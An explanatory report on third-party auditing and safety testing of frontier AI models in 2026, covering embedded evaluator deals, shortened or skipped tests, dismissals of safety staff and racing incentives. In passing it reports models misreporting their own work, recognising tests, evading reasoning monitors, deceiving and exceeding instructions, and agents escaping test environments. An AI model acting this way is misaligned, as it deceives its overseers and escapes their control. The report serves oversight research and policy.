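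*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction in Apollo's agreement. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo has to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that outsiders can rarely get elsewhere. Apollo may still tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

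NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

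### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what the pilot covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

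Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Chen was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

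The public announcement gives each side something to point to. It described two stages, and for the first it promised only "selected" models and checkpoints, which fits Chen's reference to initial access. But it also listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
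- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives nearly the same list. Part of one model's training could provide some evidence about the first claim, but very little about the third. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims.

A thorough audit can still be uninformative if its scope is narrow. Suppose training has ten parts and a harmful behavior is equally likely to begin in any of them. An auditor who examines one part perfectly has a 10% chance of seeing where the behavior began. The auditor could still find traces of it later in training, but only with access to those checkpoints.

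Negotiations were continuing in early December, so OpenAI may still widen the access. Apollo's right to describe the limits on that access publicly has already been useful. Without it, outsiders might have assumed the eventual reports covered all four claims.

### What Anthropic's pledge has produced

Anthropic has so far gone further. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Sizov quotes the company as saying it encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

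Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

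| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Approved employees, others once OpenAI is involved |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Results by early December | Two reports | None yet; dispute over scope |

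The first results, published on 5 November, show that METR was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

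Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, under categories that sound narrow. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of material that it said had several plausible interpretations.

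Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a commercial reason, but also a safety one if faster progress elsewhere increases the danger. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted for a particular redaction.

### The case for limiting access

Developers have real reasons to worry about audits. Someone who steals an auditor's login could get into the developer's systems and copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Auditors who work in the developer's offices may also overhear how engineers solve problems, which is valuable to a competitor even if the auditors never take away a document.

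Charnock and colleagues argue that an embedded audit can be safer than a remote one because the auditor works on the company's own devices and premises. The company can also record what auditors look at, screen what they take away and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. An auditor under these restrictions could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor the day after leaving.

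Legal exposure is harder to remove. An auditor's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If audits are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on this risk, while a more careless competitor avoids it. Some developers might reasonably refuse audits for that reason, but it is also a reason to require them of every developer.

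Audits also take time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, and few people are qualified to do them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the development team. He also said that documents, however many there are, are useless if the auditors cannot talk to people.

The methods are also immature. No agreed standard defines a rigorous audit of a leading AI company, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says researchers don't really know how to deal with models that adapt to the person testing them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Auditors can hardly develop methods for examining internal systems without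 seeing any, though a developer could fairly say that a small pilot is the right way to start.

Most of these arguments support controlling what information leaves the company better than they support restricting what a vetted auditor can see inside it.

### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

People often judge an auditor's independence by who pays. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it said that payment never depended on the results.

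Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as payment. Transluce receives no fee, but OpenAI chose it, approves its embedded staff and decides what more they may see. The two also plan a fuller assessment in 2027. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing periods and limited interfaces to this. An evaluator that is too critical may not be invited back, and an organisation that exists to test the strongest models can do little without access to them. Developers have at times withheld access even from the UK government's institute.

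An evaluator might give in to this pressure without lying, by dropping a request for records, accepting a narrower question or softening a summary. Apollo's public complaint shows that evaluators sometimes resist, but nobody can count how often they decide not to complain.

An auditor's other ties to a developer can matter too. Accenture became a business partner of Anthropic in 2025, so it has an interest in Anthropic's success. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He still thinks all four of OpenAI's choices are good. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it is closer to helping the developer than to checking the developer's work.

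Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that having auditors work inside a company risks "cultural capture", in which they come to see things as their hosts do. Chiodo described auditors who get a desk and a badge, join the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. He also insists that auditors need access to people, so rotating auditors is probably more sensible than keeping them out.

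Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison omits that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 473 plants either to keep this arrangement or to be audited under new rules.

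Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules changed their behaviour rather than just replacing bad auditors with good ones.

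Honest audits also led the plants to pollute less, probably because their operators expected the regulator to act on the results. Emissions fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors can mislead systematically when the audited company chooses and pays them, but weaker evidence about how large the effect would be for AI. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results, and many refuse payment. Their main temptation is to protect their access, an incentive the trial did not study. The trial also can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most, because the new rules were introduced together.

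AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer can measure the same pollutant at a chimney again, but two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive anyone. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a polluting plant, while an AI developer may face only embarrassment after a bad report on its model.

Repeat checks are probably the easiest part to copy. A second team with the same access could regrade a random fifth of the transcripts used in an audit. If the first team had misreported ten of them, the second would have an 89% chance of drawing at least one. A central fund could pay for both teams, perhaps using a levy on developers. Random assignment would be harder because so few organisations can do the work, and it would achieve little if developers could refuse the assigned auditor access.

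## Which tests have been skipped, shortened or overruled

Critics who say a developer "skipped" a test may mean any of five things. Suppose they say the bank skipped the test for false claims about blocked cards. The table lists what may have happened and the evidence an outsider would need to prove each possibility.

| What happened | At the bank | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
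| Nobody ran the test | No one asked the chatbot about stolen cards | The full list of tests, since an omission leaves no result |
| Testers had too little time | They had two days and never tried it with a slow card system | Start and end dates, or testers willing to talk |
| Testers had an earlier version | They tested the March chatbot, and the bank launched the May one | Version numbers for both |
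| The developer kept the results private | The test found false claims, but customers never heard about them | A leak, a lawsuit or a late report |
| Managers overruled the results | The chatbot failed, and the bank launched it anyway | The results, the pass mark and a record of the decision |

Developers usually hold most of the evidence that a test was skipped, shortened or overruled. The public record is mainly what testers have told journalists and what companies chose to publish or admitted after something went wrong.

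### Tests that nobody ran

OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. This is the clearest omission on record, and it doesn't seem to have been deliberate.

A developer can also drop a test on purpose. In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which severe dangers it tests for before a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with them through its terms of use and by monitoring released models. This risk is awkward to leave until after release because people who have been misled rarely know to complain.

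Models in internal use may also go untested. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan thought too little red teaming had potentially contributed to recent incidents, though he cited no specific case. OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards in the tests that led to the July breaches. There is less evidence that laboratories failed to test models before staff used them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment.

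### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they got "just days" for work that would normally take several months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two. One person testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

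Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI also defended its use of automated tools and its testing of "near final" models. In these replies, neither Heidecke nor OpenAI disputed the testers' dates.

The defence is partly fair. A program can send a model 10,000 prompts overnight, so a fixed set of questions no longer needs months. But people still need time to get to know a model and invent new ways to make it fail. Suppose these testers find a constant share of the remaining problems each day, and half of all the problems within 60 days. In five days, they would find about 6%.

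City AM also reports that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. If that was true in 2025, OpenAI has since begun testing more rigorously, or at least documents more of its testing. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for two levels of biological danger.

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days of access instead of weeks, through a shared, rate-limited interface. They did not name the companies, and the article includes no company's reply. These accounts and the 2025 ones don't establish a trend, because they may come from different people working with different developers.

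Money limits these tests too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company told him its model could search the open internet for flaws instead. That would be cheaper but would mean testing on other people's systems, which is how the July incidents caused damage.

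### Testing one version and releasing another

Some testers in the 2025 report complained that OpenAI evaluated less advanced versions of its models than the ones it released. A "near final" version could differ from the released one in trivial or important ways, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing what changed.

Some mismatch between the tested and released versions is hard to avoid, because developers test models partly to change them. While testing GPT-6.2, OpenAI noticed that its models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. It then adjusted which high-risk requests they refused, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says this partly fixed the problem. After such a change, a developer can rerun every test, rerun only the tests the change might affect, or release a model that nobody has fully tested. The second option is usually reasonable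 if the system card identifies the version behind each result. Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4 left a gap because Apollo tested an early version and never the final one.

Developers can also test the right model in the wrong setting. Alan Chan argued that the evaluations developers publish "maybe have not been representative" of the settings where they had used a model. A system card that reports how often a product's filters stop an attack provides little evidence about how the same model behaves inside the company with the filters off.

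### Missing and late system cards

Several companies released major models in 2025 before publishing their test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental and that it had already carried out safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

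A developer that releases a model without a card may still have tested it, but customers have to choose a model without seeing the results, and outside researchers can't look for gaps in the testing while there is still time to fill them. City AM quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on why companies could do this: "There's no law saying they have to tell the public". That was in 2025, before the newer reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union.

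OpenAI has done better more recently. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, the day Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the launch. The card includes outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

### Results that did not stop a release

OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. This is the best-known case of managers overruling a test result, although the testers had reported an impression rather than a score.

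GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is harder to classify. Mowshowitz picked out several results in its system card that were worse than GPT-6 Astra's. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. The larger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, and it strengthened its safeguards before release.

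Managers overrule a test when a model fails a standard they set beforehand and they release it anyway. Releasing a model that scores worse on some tests is not necessarily overruling them. If the bank's new chatbot makes slightly more false claims about cards but no longer leaks account details, launching it may be sensible. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the worse scores, but without a numerical standard for each test, readers cannot tell whether the model failed any of them.

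### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 a failed test did stop a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

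By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Working without human help is also when a model that exceeds its instructions can do the most damage.

This is good evidence that alignment tests can block a launch at OpenAI, but it's less certain that they would if the pressure to release were greater. OpenAI already had new models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month before and two smaller GPT-6 models had followed on 22 September. It was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. Cancelling a public release doesn't by itself stop staff from using a model, though Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well.

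Other precautions had also delayed OpenAI's work that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes additional evaluations of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, which led the company to rate the model "Critical" in cybersecurity. That rating required stronger safeguards, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for this reason. According to Gioino, the company also disclosed in late September that agents had escaped from another test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

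The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal reported its cancellation, which OpenAI confirmed a few hours later. Companies may have quietly cancelled other models after bad test results. If so, the public record makes testing look less effective than it is, because outsiders mainly see the models that developers released.

### How the UK institute lost early access

The UK AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

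The US government was at least partly responsible. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both developers not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

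American officials said they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. One told Politico this was "because they're American companies" and added that it had been the policy for every new frontier model. The concern has some basis, since a government may want time to patch its own systems before more people get access to a model that can find new holes in software. But the UK institute was also looking for dangerous abilities, and giving one more careful tester access would add little to the risk.

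Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access quickly to domestic and international partners. The Politico and Bloomberg reports came two days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. Neither company responded to Kelly before publication.

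The request concerned the order of testing and did not ban the UK institute from testing. But if the launch date is fixed, testing second can leave the institute too little time. For example, if the US review takes three weeks and the launch is in four, the institute has one week.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give the institute early access. By November, the system cards for both GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's version 5.2 models included work by the institute. The episode shows that voluntary testing is fragile, since a third party's request was enough to interrupt it, but it is poor evidence that developers wanted to avoid a test.

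### What developers promise to do

Comparing what every developer has promised in writing is more systematic than relying on news stories, which tend to cover the worst cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These policies describe how a company will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks.

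The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

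| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks against limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is more informative than the median because a company can less easily dismiss a practice that a direct competitor has already adopted. It could object to a comparison with nuclear power, which had decades to develop its standards, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The gap is widest in governance, where a company mostly needs to assign responsibilities rather than solve a scientific problem.

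Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their existing categories, which include biological weapons and hacking. For testing, this is the most important gap. GPT-4o's sycophancy was outside the categories that could block a launch, so a company could follow a framework like these and still miss it.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. They mainly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and the scoring took some judgement. The scores are also a year old, and OpenAI, for example, has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which works alongside its Preparedness Framework and covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

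### Which stages go missing most often

Nobody has reliable counts of skipped tests. In the recorded cases, most problems involve outside testing before release or testing before internal use. Developers probably skip their own model-level tests for dangerous capabilities least often, since recent system cards report those tests at length.

That pattern partly reflects who can speak publicly. An outside tester who gets three days with a model may complain to a journalist, but an employee who does the same about a cancelled internal test risks losing their job. Companies that build products on other people's models attract even less attention. If a bank never red-teams its chatbot, there is usually no system card or outside tester to reveal the omission. Kennedy and colleagues question whether such companies test properly, which suggests that product-stage tests could be the ones skipped most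 often, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

### How an organisation comes to skip a test

If a launch date is set before testing starts, a delay in training can shorten the testing. If the bank's chatbot takes three weeks longer to build than planned and the launch date stays the same, a four-week test becomes a one-week test without anyone deciding that a week is enough. Sources in the 2025 report described something similar with o3, whose expected launch left some testers less than a week. But a launch date isn't always final. OpenAI had one for GPT-6.1 Astra and abandoned it.

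Reporting lines affect how a company handles failed tests. If the head of testing reports to the head of product, failed results go to someone who will miss a target if the launch slips. A separate risk officer at executive level can take the result to the chief executive or the board. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described such a position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether the tests took place.

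In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI does not say whom its expert testers reported to. None of the cases here includes public proof that a head of product silenced a test team. That mechanism is plausible but the least well documented of those discussed.

Someone also needs the authority to stop work. Most of the frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and they use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff restarted the tests without realising how much the earlier warning signs mattered. Under a newer rule, OpenAI pauses work by default after the most severe alerts, so staff do not need the courage to call for a pause themselves.

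Flexible pass marks have a similar effect. Suppose the bank wants no more than one false claim in 1,000 conversations about cards but doesn't write that limit down. If the test finds 1.4, a manager can decide afterwards that anything up to 1.5 is acceptable. To avoid this temptation, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before they saw the real rates, and a developer could do the same with pass marks. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning.

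In its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that this line drew criticism. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Announcing a change is more honest than making it silently. But several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the whole industry.

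A test becomes a formality when the developer cares more about completing it than about learning the result. Testers in the 2025 report said OpenAI had sometimes referred to an earlier model's capabilities instead of testing the new model. That can be reasonable if the new model is clearly weaker, but if it is stronger, the documentation looks complete while its most important entry describes the earlier model. A test can also become a formality gradually, when a developer keeps running it even though every recent model passes. One example is the standard set of harmful requests that OpenAI retired as a measure of progress when it released GPT-5.

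Staff often know about these problems first, but they may be afraid to speak up. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better whistleblower protection. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that signatories said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies.

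### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over speaking up became more serious in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its outside inquiry. Wang was a programme manager. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already written to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company may have limited the inquiry, an audit by METR and Redwood Research.

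When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

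The researchers tell a different story. On 8 October they published a four-page letter addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied giving The Information, a technology news site, the concerns it had reported about monitoring the Astra model, and they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Each also described the reason separately:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
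- Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.
- Balesni said he believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

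Both accounts may be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an auditor, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets and may have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what each person shared, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

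Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outside auditors. The letter described current employees as "afraid to speak", and employees who can't tell exactly what they may share will probably share less than they are allowed to. That would make outside audits less useful, because auditors rely on staff to tell them which records to ask for. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as one of its four embedded assessors in November. But OpenAI also limited assessors' conversations with employees, which suggests that the fear of narrower access had some basis.

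## Commercial reasons to test less

A company with nothing to hide may still test less because it expects another week of testing to cost more than it will get back.

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and must choose between launching now and testing for one more week. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 10% chance that the model still has a serious flaw, which would do $2 billion of harm after launch. If the flaw exists, the extra week raises the chance of finding and fixing it by 30 percentage points. The delay costs the developer $20 million in profit.

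The week of testing costs $20 million and prevents an average of $60 million of harm (10% × 30% × $2 billion). But if the developer would bear only a fifth of that harm, through refunds, lost customers and fines, testing would save it an average of only $12 million, so it skips the week and launches on Monday.

In general, a developer gains from another week of testing only if

p × d × H × b > C,

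where p is the chance of a flaw, d is the added chance of catching it, H is the harm, b is the share of the harm that the developer bears, and C is the cost of delay. In the example, b would have to be more than a third.

A developer that bears a smaller share of the harm also stops testing sooner. Suppose each further week of testing has a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Each week that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely, so the harm that the next week is expected to avert falls from $60 million to about $43 million, then $31 million, $22 million and $16 million. For society, the first four weeks are worth their cost and the fifth is not. A developer that bears half the harm stops after two weeks, and one that bears a fifth doesn't run even the first.

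The example includes only the developer's lost profit as a loss from delay. Users also go a week without a product that may be useful to them, and if that loss is large, shorter testing would be better for society too.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The developer's share of the loss depends on who is harmed and whether anyone can trace the harm to the model. If the bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a stolen card is blocked, the bank will probably refund the customer and complain to its supplier. If a criminal uses the same model to write fraudulent letters to another bank's customers, the victims have no contract with the first bank or its supplier and may never learn which model wrote the letters.

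Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who suffers the psychological and social harm. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

The same developer can therefore test for one flaw but not another. Suppose it would bear 60% of the harm from false claims about cards but 5% of the harm from fraudulent letters. With the other numbers unchanged, a week of testing for false claims saves it $36 million, and a week of testing for fraudulent letters saves it $3 million. It would run only the test for false claims, although both tests are worth the same to society.

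### What a rival adds

Competition raises the cost of waiting. Suppose a week's delay also gives a rival a 5% chance of taking customers worth $600 million in profit. That adds $30 million to the developer's expected cost, bringing it to $50 million. It adds nothing to society's cost, because the profit goes to another company. Even a developer that bore 80% of the harm would now launch on Monday.

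*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

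Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to its own risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost:

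s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

| Risk of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
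|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the risk here. But when capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 5, e = 0.5) and teams know only their own capability, more rivals lower the risk, from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

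The assumption that one team wins everything fits a race to a decisive technology better than a chatbot launch, where a developer that arrives a week late still has customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In the paper, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

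Gan's labs face a version of the Monday decision in which the delay is measured in months. A one-month delay lowers the value of a lab's stake by about 2.75%: 0.25% because money later is worth less than money now, and 2.5% because the lab's odds of the prize get worse. The lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the lab only if the month improves everyone's chance of survival by about three times 2.75%, or 8.3%. If a rule slowed all three labs together, no lab's odds of the prize would get worse, and an improvement of 0.25% would be enough.

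In Gan's calculations, the racing labs take 18 months to get from models that automate machine-learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all the labs kept to the best common pace, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that labs would choose to race at that speed.

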